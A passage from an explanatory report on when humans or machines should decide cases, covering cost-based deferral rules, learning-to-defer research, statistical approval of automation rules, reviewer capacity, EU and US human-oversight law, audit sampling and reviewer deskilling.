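| The machine reports low confidence | Depends on the system | Mixed. Confidence worked for photographs but not for Xu and colleagues. |
| A machine can measure the disputed fact better than people can see it | The machine | Strong for tennis, where Almog and colleagues know where every ball landed. |
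| The human cannot act and harm is seconds away | The machine | Strong in principle. The statistics are counts of rescues without a comparison group. |
| The two disagree, a human must approve the decision, and a skilled second person is available | The second person | Moderate. Berger and colleagues found gains over advice in 10 datasets, but by recombining past answers. |

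## Turning the results into a rule

Error rates for each stratum show who is more accurate there. They don't settle who should decide, because a person's time costs money. The human should decide a kind of case only if the errors avoided are worth more than the time spent:

(e_M − e_H) × C > c

Here *e_M* and *e_H* are the machine's and the human's error rates in the stratum, *C* is the cost of an error and *c* is the cost of one human review. If false alarms and misses do different amounts of harm, the left-hand side becomes the machine's average loss per case minus the human's.

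Suppose an error costs the office $1,000 and a review costs $60, while the machine's verdict costs almost nothing. A review is then worth paying for only if the human is more than 6 percentage points more accurate than the machine. On unusual applications the human is only 5 points more accurate, which saves an average of $50 per application, so the machine should decide them.

That conclusion treats all unusual applications alike. Suppose half of the 500 unusual applications with both verdicts were mild and half severe, with these error rates.

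| Applications | Machine | Human | Value of the human's advantage | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2% | 4% | −$20 | Machine |
| Unusual, taken together | 20% | 15% | $50 | Machine |
| Unusual and mild | 16% | 6% | $100 | Human |
| Unusual and severe | 24% | 24% | $0 | Machine |

The human should now take the mild applications, where $60 of review time saves $100. Over a year of 15,000 applications, letting the machine decide everything leads to 1,200 errors costing $1.2 million. Giving the human all 5,000 unusual applications cuts the errors to 950, but the reviews bring the total cost to $1.25 million. Giving the human only the 2,500 mild ones also leaves 950 errors but requires half as many reviews, which lowers the total to $1.1 million.

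This rule gives people the easier half of the unusual applications, whereas organisations tend to send people the hardest cases. Difficulty is a reason to send a case to a person only if people handle hard cases better than the machine does. A finer split could reverse the rule again, since people may be much better at judging some severe applications and the machine at judging others. The office would have to test any such split on new applications, for the reasons given earlier.

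The savings are also uncertain. With 500 applications, the human's 5-point advantage has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so it is worth between $16 and $84 per application. The human is almost certainly more accurate on unusual applications, but the data don't show whether the extra accuracy is worth the $60 cost of a review. For the mild ones alone, the range is $55 to $145, so review is very likely worth the cost. The $1,000 cost of an error is also an estimate, and if the real cost is more than $1,200, reviewing all the unusual applications is better than reviewing none of them.

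### Who decides when the evidence is inconclusive

An office that can't tell which choice is better still needs a default. One option is to let the human decide unless the machine has proved better. A person can explain a decision to whoever it affects, listen to an objection and answer for a mistake. European Union data protection rules also give people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. People may also notice facts that nobody recorded, and a test on a few hundred cases will probably miss the rare events in which such facts matter most. For instance, when a software fault at the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline produced wrong scores, call workers resisted many of them.

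Letting people decide by default also makes the missing evidence cheaper to collect. Recording the machine's shadow verdict on every case costs almost nothing, whereas the office pays $60 for each human shadow verdict when the machine decides.

The opposite default lets the machine decide unless the human has proved better. A machine that follows fixed rules treats identical applications the same way, and its owner can test a correction on thousands of past cases before applying it everywhere. Human overrides also have a weak record, since both meta-analyses found that people with AI advice did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes two ways human supervision fails. People commit *omission errors* when they miss a mistake that the system didn't flag, and *commission errors* when they follow bad advice despite contrary information.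 An organisation whose reviewer approves nearly everything appears to have oversight but gets little benefit from it.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) describes the scholar Aziz Huq's legal version of this argument. He accepts that automated decisions are flawed, but argues that governments should respond with "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". He says a general right to a human decision could block improvements, and he sees no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to fix. He concedes that machines may be unable to match people at some decisions.

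Huq's argument is strongest where someone is measuring and correcting the machine's errors. Otherwise, the human default seems safer, at least until there is enough evidence to replace it. Managers can also work out what that default costs and ask whether accountability is worth that much to them. On the best estimates, having people decide all the unusual applications would cost the office a net $10 per application, or $50,000 a year.

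### Comparing worst cases

Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing when the data give only bounds. Suppose a law creates a new kind of application. The human gets 24% of them wrong, so each one costs an average of $300, made up of $240 in errors and $60 in time. The office knows only that the machine's error rate is between 4% and 34%, so each application would cost an average of between $40 and $340 if the machine decided.

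The *maximin* criterion picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is the human, whose worst outcome is $300, compared with $340 for the machine. *Minimax regret* considers how much worse each option could turn out than the best available choice. Choosing the human could cost the office up to $260 more than choosing the machine, while choosing the machine could cost at most $40 more than choosing the human, so minimax regret favours the machine. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two criteria, which lead to the same choice only in special cases.

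Maximin tends to favour whichever decider the office knows more about, which is often the human, so it works much like defaulting to the human. Minimax regret doesn't have this bias, but it is sensitive to the bounds. If the machine's error rate could be as high as 60%, choosing it could cost $300 more than choosing the human, and the recommendation would switch.

Mixing the two options can lower the maximum regret further. If the office sends a random 13% of the new applications to the human and the rest to the machine, it can lose at most about $35 per application, whichever turns out to be better. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a similar result for a planner whose experiment measures something close to, but not exactly, the effect that matters. Under minimax regret, the planner should follow the experiment if the possible discrepancy is small, randomise if it is larger,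 and ignore the experiment if it is very large. Randomising also gives the office a fair comparison between the human and the machine.

A more cautious approach takes the existing policy as the default, whether a person or an automated system decides under it. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) developed a method for cases where a fixed rule has always treated people with the same scores alike, so there is no record of how the alternative would have worked for them. The method calculates the range of results a new policy could produce, selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, and lets the organisation limit the chance of ending up worse off than under the existing policy. The narrow rule for following the risk score in Dane County came from similar reasoning. This approach reduces the risk of a harmful change, but it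 also favours the existing policy, which may never have been tested.

### Learning to defer

The office chose its strata by hand. Computer scientists have tried to make software learn directly which cases to hand over, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) reviews how the idea developed. Work going back to Chow in 1970 let a program decline to answer when it was too uncertain. In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed also considering how well the person would do, so that the program may hand over a case it is fairly confident about if the person would do even better.

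The *learning to defer* method trains a program to minimise the loss of the combined system, plus a constant penalty γ for every case it hands to the human. If an error counts as 1, the office's figures give γ = 60/1,000 = 0.06, so the method applies the same cost criterion to each case instead of each stratum.

Madras and colleagues trained two neural networks together, one to judge the cases and one to decide who should judge them, so the first could specialize in the cases it would keep. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag extended the approach to questions with more than two answers, using a single network that can either answer or defer. Their training objective leads to the best rule, given enough data.

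Leitão and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, explain why the method is hard to use in practice. It needs a human verdict on every training case, but a fraud team may review only the most suspicious 5% of purchases. Those purchases are unlike the rest, so using them to fill in the missing verdicts is unreliable. A network that has specialised in the cases it keeps is also of little use on the cases it hands over, so it can't advise the analysts or replace them when they are away. The basic method also ignores staffing limits and needs outcomes that the decision itself may hide. An office that has collected shadow verdicts on a random sample already has the human verdicts it needs. It can also avoid the problem of specialisation by keeping its existing machine and learning only the rule for handing over cases.

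### Asking people about part of a case

A person can sometimes judge only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose the questions on which human judgement would help most. They used about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence. A language model rated every aspect, a selection rule picked some for human judgement, and a statistical model combined the ratings to predict the reviewers' average score.

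When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini for an overall score directly, it was off by 1.9 points on average. A statistical model that used only the AI's ratings of the ten aspects was off by about 0.7. Adding a human rating of one well-chosen aspect reduced the error to less than 0.55. With the two GPT models they tested, two or three human ratings usually predicted the score as well as all ten did. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose ratings were less accurate, it took four or five.

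In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking about an aspect is

(effect on the final score)² × (variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings can't predict)

An aspect is worth asking about only if the AI is likely to disagree strongly with people about it and it has a large effect on the overall score. The researchers also tried choosing aspects by likely disagreement alone, but this worked less well, since reviewers and the AI may disagree strongly about something that hardly affects the overall score.

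The experiment probably overstates how much work the method would save. A language model extracted the human ratings from complete reviews written by people who had presumably read the whole paper. Nobody asked these reviewers to judge only two or three aspects. Someone asked only about the rigour of the evidence would still have to read most of the paper, so using 20–30% of the human information would not save 70–80% of reviewers' time.

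### Machine alone, human alone or human with advice

When a case goes to a person, the organisation still has to choose whether to show them the AI's opinion. Testing every possible policy would take far too many experiments. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that, under one assumption, a single curve is enough to choose a policy. The curve, *V(x)*, gives the share of cases that people judge correctly when the AI tells them that the probability of "true" is *x*. An AI whose probabilities are accurate would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should decide when that probability is higher than *V(x)*. Economists call such a curve a *sufficient statistic* because the designer needs to know nothing else about how people behave.

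They estimated the curve from 1,501 people, who each checked 30 factual statements with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to follow it. The best policy was therefore to automate those cases and send the rest to people.

The researchers then tested five policies on a new group of participants. The table also includes full automation, whose accuracy they calculated, and the average human time per statement, counting automated statements as taking zero time.

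| Policy | Accuracy | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without advice | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide, seeing one of three levels of probability | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

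The two policies that divided the work did best, and showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements made no significant difference. Accuracy under each policy was within 1.6 points of the curve's prediction, which is good evidence for the method. However, people without advice did somewhat better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people. The curve assumes they are not.

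Accounting for human time changes the best policy. The most accurate policy gains 1.6 points over full automation but takes 20 seconds of human time per statement, or about 21 minutes for each extra correct answer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. At the edges of the band from 33% to 69%, people are no more accurate than the AI, so any charge for their time narrows the band. With the office's costs, the human would take only statements on which *V(x)* exceeded the AI's accuracy by more than 6 points.

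According to Agarwal and colleagues, participants used the AI poorly mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Professional fact-checkers might do better, and a newer AI would be uncertain about fewer statements.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a different mistake, in which people count the same evidence twice. A doctor might read a test result, see that the AI also suspects the disease, and treat this as independent confirmation, although the AI relied on the same test. In the paper's model, new information from the AI improves a person's judgement but double-counting worsens it, so someone who double-counts can do worse with advice than without it. This would never happen to a perfectly rational person.

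The balance depends on how good the AI is and on the *overlap*, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Even a weak AI helps if the overlap is below one half, but a weak AI does harm if the overlap is higher. The table applies the model's formulas to an overlap of two-thirds. Precision measures how reliable a source is, and is set to 1 for both the human and the information available beforehand. The last three columns give the average squared error, so lower is better.

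| AI's precision | Human alone | Human with AI advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.500** | 0.507 | 0.667 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | **0.481** | 0.500 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.456 | **0.417** |

As the AI improves, the best arrangement changes from the human alone to the human with advice, and then to the AI alone. With this overlap, advice is best only while the AI's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times the human's. If the overlap is above three-quarters, advice is never best.

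Amin and colleagues did not test the model on people, and they leave measuring overlap in real settings to others. The model does suggest that an organisation should test people with and without advice in each stratum, because a tool that is accurate on its own may still worsen its users' decisions. It also suggests building tools that report what the user is likely to have missed.

### Showing that a rule is safe before using it

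All these methods estimate which rule is best, but a manager may also want a guarantee against approving a bad one. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers such a guarantee for an AI that drafts an answer, has a second AI score it, and revises it if the score is too low. A rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of attempts allowed. If none of those attempts reaches the score, a human expert does the task.

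The organisation sets a tolerance, such as errors in at most 5% of the answers it releases without review. It then runs the AI on pilot tasks, choosing the required score at random for each one, and experts check the answers that the AI would have released. For each rule, the method calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 5%. It approves the rule if that probability is low enough, then picks the approved rule that automates the most work. If it approves none, experts keep every task.

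The arithmetic is simplest when the experts find no errors. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance that *n* answers are all correct is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so 59 correct answers in a row are enough to approve a single rule at the usual 5% risk of approving a bad one. With ten rules to test, the risk of approving at least one bad rule is greater. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by ten, so each rule must pass at 0.5%, which takes 104 correct answers in a row.

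These are minimum figures. A rule with a true error rate of 1.2% would get through 59 answers without an error only about half the time. The experts have to check 93 answers to approve a single rule despite one error, and 124 to approve it despite two.

Cho and Sun use a more efficient correction based on Holm's method, which makes the test easier for the remaining rules each time one passes. They also give extra weight to the rules that allow the most attempts, since those automate the most work. One expert check can count towards several rules, because an answer that reaches the required score on the second attempt would also be released under any rule that requires the same score and allows more attempts.

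They tried the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with a 5% tolerance and a 10% risk of approving a bad rule. They compared 30 rules, each combining one of three required scores with a maximum of one to ten attempts. By the tenth attempt, 88.7% of the AI's answers were correct, so releasing all of them would have exceeded the 5% tolerance.

| Answers checked in the pilot | Average share of tasks automated | Errors among released answers |
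|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 2,000 | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 24.2% | 1.2% |

The AI did not improve between the rows. The organisation had a good rule from the start, but with only 1,000 checked answers it usually lacked the evidence to approve it. Each figure is an average over 30 repetitions of the pilot, and nearly all the repetitions ended either with no approved rule or with the same one. That rule requires a perfect score within ten attempts and automates 25% of tasks. The method approved it in 3 of the 30 pilots with 1,000 checked answers and in 29 of the 30 with 5,000.

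So many checks were necessary partly because most went to rules that had no chance of succeeding. The AI reached a perfect score on only a quarter of the questions but reached the two lower scores on most of them. At most about 130 of every 1,000 checks therefore went to the strict rule. An organisation that tests fewer and stricter rules can use fewer checks, though it may miss a better rule.

Simpler rules that relied on the second AI alone did badly. Releasing an answer after three or five high scores in a row automated 77% to 87% of tasks, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring several perfect scores in a row met the error limit but automated at most 1.3% of tasks.

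The number of checks needed to approve a rule grows quickly as its true error rate approaches the limit. In simulations with a 10% limit, a rule with a 5% error rate needed 600 checks to be approved reliably, and one with a 9% error rate needed 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this kind of growth. On 1,676 especially hard questions, the strict rule's observed error rate was 1.5%, yet 800 checks were never enough to approve it at the 5% limit. At a 10% limit, they were enough in 22 of 30 pilots.

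Although the method is meant for human experts, none took part in this test. The correct answers came from an existing benchmark, which the researchers corrected with the help of an AI coding tool. Real experts would sometimes disagree or make mistakes, but the guarantee treats their judgement as correct.

A limit on errors also tests something different from the cost criterion. With a 5% limit, the office could automate its routine applications, where the machine errs on 2%. It would have to send every severe application to a person, at $60 each, because the machine errs on 24% of them. But the person also errs on 24%, so the reviews would not lower the error rate. A fixed limit makes sense where people reliably meet it. Otherwise, the office should compare the machine with the people who would replace it.

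The savings from the rule also have to cover the cost of the checks. At $60 each, 5,000 checks cost $300,000. If the approved rule then automates a quarter of applications, the office recovers that sum after about 20,000 applications, or 16 months at 15,000 a year, leaving aside any difference in errors. The extra cost is much smaller if the pilot uses live applications that people would have reviewed anyway.

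### When there are too few reviewers

The cost criterion assumes that the office can buy as much human time as it wants. The mild applications make up a sixth of its work, or about 10 a day over 250 working days. If each reviewer completes four a day, two reviewers fall behind by two applications a day, and the backlog reaches 500 by the end of the year. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the general condition for a stable queue:

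(cases arriving per day × share sent to people) ÷ (number of reviewers × reviews each completes per day) < 1

The ratio is 1.25 with two reviewers and 0.83 with three. If the office can't hire a third, it has to send people fewer cases and give priority to those where an hour of review prevents the most harm. A half-hour review that saves $100 should come before a one-hour review that saves $150. The same reasoning applies within a team. Leitão and colleagues point out that an analyst who is better than everyone else at everything should take only the cases on which the others are most likely to err. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how to discover who is good at what while staying within such staffing limits.

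Even a stable queue can be long on some days. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of delay to the criterion, so that a case goes to a person only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of making the queue longer. Suppose each application costs the office $4 for every review it has to wait for, including its own. Reviewing a mild application saves $100 and costs $60, which leaves $40 to cover the delay. If ten applications are already waiting, the new one has to wait for eleven reviews, so the delay costs $44 and the machine should decide. The best rule therefore changes with the length of the queue, even if the person and the machine remain as accurate as before.

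Saketos and colleagues also consider an office that doesn't yet know how accurate its machine is and learns this only from the cases it sends to human reviewers. If the machine does well on the first few, the office may stop sending that kind of case and never discover that the early results were luck. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming that the machine is as inaccurate as the evidence plausibly allows. It sends reviewers more cases at first and fewer as the evidence builds up, while taking the queue into account. They assume that reviewers are always right, so an office whose reviewers make mistakes would have to subtract their expected errors from the saving.

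Asking reviewers to work faster could shorten the queue, but they may make more errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes plotting reviewers' error rates against their daily workload for each type of task, and keeping the workload safely below the point at which errors begin to rise. In the office, the human's error rate of 6% on mild applications may hold only at four reviews a day. If it rose to 12% at eight a day, the human's advantage over the machine would shrink to 4 percentage points, worth $40. The office should then return the mild applications to the machine, unless the faster pace also brought the cost of each review below $40.

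## Putting the rule into force and re-testing it

The cheapest rule for the office may be unlawful. If the office handles applications for jobs, credit or public benefits, European law limits how much of the decision it can leave to a machine, and some American states have their own limits.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include systems used in recruitment, credit assessment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override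 or reverse that output "in any particular situation", and to stop the system safely.

The Act therefore allows a deference rule. If the office's system is high-risk, the machine's decisions on severe applications can stand by default, but someone must be able to reverse them. The office should log these reversals separately, because if they become common, it is no longer following the rule it tested.

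For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although law enforcement and border control can be exempt. If each person accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4%. If the same misleading photographs fool both of them, the figure could be as high as 20%.

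These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that a hiring system marketed before the deadline could stay outside the law indefinitely.

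The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, a person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A decision may therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it off.

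The EU is considering changes to the GDPR. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise between member states appeared to drop a proposed rewrite of Article 22. Member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

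An American example is California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. A health insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do that. The software can still approve care, so the law in effect gives the human a monopoly on one of the two verdicts. (Private Medicare plans, like those in the nH Predict lawsuit, answer mainly to federal rules.)

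None of these laws requires evidence that human overrides improve decisions. California makes insurers periodically review their software's performance, but not that of the physicians who overrule it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system, but not to compare the system's errors with the overseers'. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that even defining "effective" oversight remains difficult. Companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

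### Green's objection to oversight mandates

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, thinks such laws can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight expected of them. The policies then give governments a false sense of security about using flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Oversight fails partly because overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, he said in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

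Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence for the human oversight it plans. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had democratically reviewed and approved the justification.

One reply is that oversight isn't only for accuracy. It also serves other purposes, notably people's interest in contesting a decision and having someone answer for it. Article 22 protects this interest directly, whether or not humans make fewer errors on average. A reviewer may also do better than usual on contested cases, because the applicant can supply facts the machine never had.

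This is a good argument for human review on request, but a weaker one for having a person approve every decision. In the office, the machine decides 12,500 applications a year. If 3% of applicants ask for a review, the reviews cost $22,500 at $60 each, while reviewing every application would cost $750,000. The office would still need to check some cases that nobody contests, since many people with good grounds never appeal.

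Accountability also requires that the person who answers for a decision had a real chance to change it. If a reviewer has twenty seconds per case, blaming the reviewer for a missed error protects the manager who set the pace. So even someone who values oversight mainly for accountability has reason to accept Green's demand that the agency show evidence that its overseers can do the job. But his claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. The call workers in Allegheny County, who had access to the original records, resisted many faulty scores.

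### What to log for each case

An office can collect the missing evidence by keeping a record like this one for every application.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Stratum, and when someone assigned it | Unusual and mild, 09:02 |
| Machine's version, verdict and time | Version 3.2, refuse, 09:03 |
| Human's verdict and time | Approve, 11:40 |
| Had the human seen the machine's verdict? | No |
| Who prevailed | Human, under the rule |
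| Human's reason | Letter shows income missing from the form |
| Chance of selection for audit | 2%, not selected |
| Outcome, and how the office established it | Approval was correct, according to a senior panel |

The times show whether the human decided first. They also show how long a reviewer spent on a case, which matters when the reviewer only has to confirm the machine's proposal.

Reviewers should choose their reason for disagreeing with the machine from a short list, so that the office can count the reasons, and add a note. Suppose that reviewers were right in 34 of 40 disagreements when they cited a missing document, but in only 30 of 60 when they cited "experience". The office should give the machine the missing documents if it can. It should also look more closely at the cases citing experience before letting experience alone justify an override.

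The outcome should stay blank until someone has established it. Recording a refusal as correct because the applicant didn't complain would repeat the mistake of treating appeals as a fair sample.

The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but six months is too short for many audits. A borrower may default after two years, and six months of cases provide only about half the sample that a full year would. Automatic logs also usually don't contain the human's reasons or the outcome. The office will have to record these itself, and data protection law may require it to remove names and other details that the comparison doesn't need.

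### Sampling the cases that each decider no longer sees

Once the rule is in force, the machine decides routine and severe applications and people decide mild ones. Without further checks, the office would never learn whether people had become better than the machine at severe applications. After someone has assigned each application to a stratum, the office should therefore have a computer select a small random share of every stratum. It should then get a verdict on those cases from the decider who wouldn't normally handle them.

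A shadow verdict is enough when the office can establish the right answer whichever verdict takes effect. The other decider's verdict needs to take effect only when the office couldn't otherwise learn the outcome, as when a lender refuses a loan and can't see whether the applicant would have repaid it.

A live trial can often randomise decisions in only one direction, such as from refusal to approval. Suppose a lender's staff refuse 1,000 applicants a year whom its machine would accept. The lender could grant loans to a random 50 of them. If 15 default at a cost of $2,000 each, the test would cost $30,000, minus the interest from the other 35. Similarly, an insurer could pay a random share of the claims that its physicians would deny and its software would approve, so that nobody loses care because of the experiment.

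Randomising live decisions is unacceptable when a wrong verdict could cause serious, irreversible harm, as when a patient is sent home even though the doctor believes they have cancer. It is also ruled out where the law reserves the decision for one party. Some rules are safe only if everyone follows them every time. If pilots ignored a random 2% of collision advisories, they would recreate the danger that led to the Überlingen collision. Simulators and shadow verdicts can test such rules without putting anyone at risk.

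The office should report results for each stratum, then an overall result weighted to a fixed reference mix, such as two-thirds routine, one-sixth mild and one-sixth severe, so that a change in the mix of applications doesn't look like a change in skill. The weighting also corrects for how the audit samples applications. If the office checks 100 applications from each stratum and finds 2, 6 and 24 errors, the raw error rate is 10.7%, but the rate at the reference mix is 6.3%.

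### What a 2% audit can detect

A 2% sample of 15,000 applications contains 300. Only about 100 of these are unusual, 50 mild and 50 severe. The table shows how well the sample would detect a doubling of the responsible decider's error rate. The office raises an alarm when it finds so many errors that, at the usual error rate, chance would produce that many no more than 5% of the time.

| Stratum and decider | Audited | Usual errors | Errors that raise an alarm | Chance of detecting a doubling |
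|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, machine | 200 | 4 | 8 or more | 55% |
| Mild, human | 50 | 3 | 7 or more | 39% |
| Severe, machine | 50 | 12 | 18 or more | 97% |

The audit would almost certainly show if the machine had begun to get half of the severe applications wrong, but it would probably miss a doubling of the human error rate on mild ones. Even if nothing had changed, at least one alarm would go off about once in nine years, so an alarm should prompt a closer check before anyone changes the rule.

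Comparing the two deciders is harder because, over all 100 unusual applications, the difference between their error rates has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. A true human advantage of 5 points would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. The true difference would have to be about 11 points to reach significance four times in five.

The office can do much better by choosing which cases to check. People decide all 2,500 mild applications anyway, and the machine's shadow verdicts cost almost nothing, so the office can see every case where the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 14% of mild applications, and the human is right in six out of seven of those cases. That gives the human's 10-point advantage.

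Human review is worth its cost only if the human's advantage over the system is more than 6 points. The two disagree on 14% of cases, so the human must be right in at least 71% of those disagreements. If the office checks 50 random disagreements and the human is right in 43, the true share is probably between 73% and 94%, so the reviews are worth paying for. A check of 50 random mild applications would include only about seven disagreements. The estimated advantage could then be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, too wide a range to show whether the reviews are worth paying for.

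Checking only disagreements misses the errors that the human and the machine both make, such as misapplying a new law in the same way, so the office also needs some fully random checks. The human shadow verdicts on the 250 audited routine and severe applications cost $60 each, or $15,000 a year, plus the cost of establishing the right answers. The rule saves about $100,000 a year compared with letting the machine decide everything.

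### When to test again

The office should re-test the rule whenever there is a new version of the machine. It can run the new version on all the past applications for which it has established the right answers, and compare the results with the old version's before any applicant is affected. This is much faster than waiting for new outcomes. The supplier should not have access to these applications, since a machine trained on them would look better than it is. This test can't measure how the new version handles kinds of application that didn't exist before.

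New kinds of case are reason enough to re-test the rule. The office might send a person any application that depends on a recent law or doesn't fit any stratum, and start a new test once it has, say, 50 of them. The AI Act's exemption for older systems ends only when a system's design changes significantly, but a deference rule can become wrong without such a change if the applicants change.

The office can easily track how often people and the machine disagree, and a change in that rate is an early warning. The office receives about 208 mild applications a month and expects 29 disagreements. If nothing has changed, chance will usually put the number between 19 and 39. A rise could mean that the machine has got worse, that the staff have got worse, or that the applications are of a kind new to one of them. A fall might mean that the machine has improved, or that reviewers have started looking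 at its answer first. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, so the office should check a batch of the disagreements.

If the cost of a review rose above $100, the human's 10-point advantage on mild applications would no longer justify the expense, even if accuracy had not changed.

### How the rule changes the people who follow it

Some changes in human performance result from the rule itself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it to help find growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

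The decline is a serious warning that the doctors may have lost some of their skill at searching unaided. But the study was not randomised, and patients or workloads may have differed between the two periods, so it does not prove that the AI caused the whole decline.

In the office, reviewers' loss of practice could make the rule appear correct. Once the machine takes all severe applications, three reviewers who share 50 shadow verdicts a year will each see about 17. If their error rate on severe applications rises from 24% to 34%, the next audit may correctly show that the machine is now clearly better, but only because the rule deprived the reviewers of practice. The office should decide in advance whether it wants to keep their skill as a backup. If so, it has to pay for more practice than the audit provides.

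Machine advice can also change what people accept as enough evidence without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether given themes were present in sets of 16 words. Some people received no help. Others received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, with or without further support, and one group received only tools for exploring the evidence.

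Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measure this threshold as

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

where *Z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A lower *c* means that the person says "yes" more readily. Plain recommendations lowered it by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations by 0.34. The tools without a recommendation had no significant effect on the threshold, but people using them took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with plain recommendations.

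Suppose an investigator recognises 50% of guilty suspects and wrongly accuses 16% of innocent ones. If the investigator's threshold fell by 0.34 and their ability stayed the same, they would recognise 63% of the guilty and accuse 25% of the innocent. If half of all suspects are guilty, accuracy would rise only from 67% to 69%, while false accusations would increase by more than half. The office needs to count false alarms and misses separately, because an audit that reported only accuracy would not show this increase.

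Participants who knew more about the task were no less affected, but all the participants were lay people solving 20 puzzles. Professionals with years of practice might respond differently.

*Rubber-stamping*, or approving the machine's answer without properly checking it, is possible only where people see that answer before making their own judgment. Very short review times are a warning sign, but a skilled reviewer may also be quick. A better test is to plant cases with known errors, as airport security services do when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. The office could show reviewers 50 closed applications with deliberately wrong machine verdicts and count how many they catch, provided the results can't affect any real applicant.

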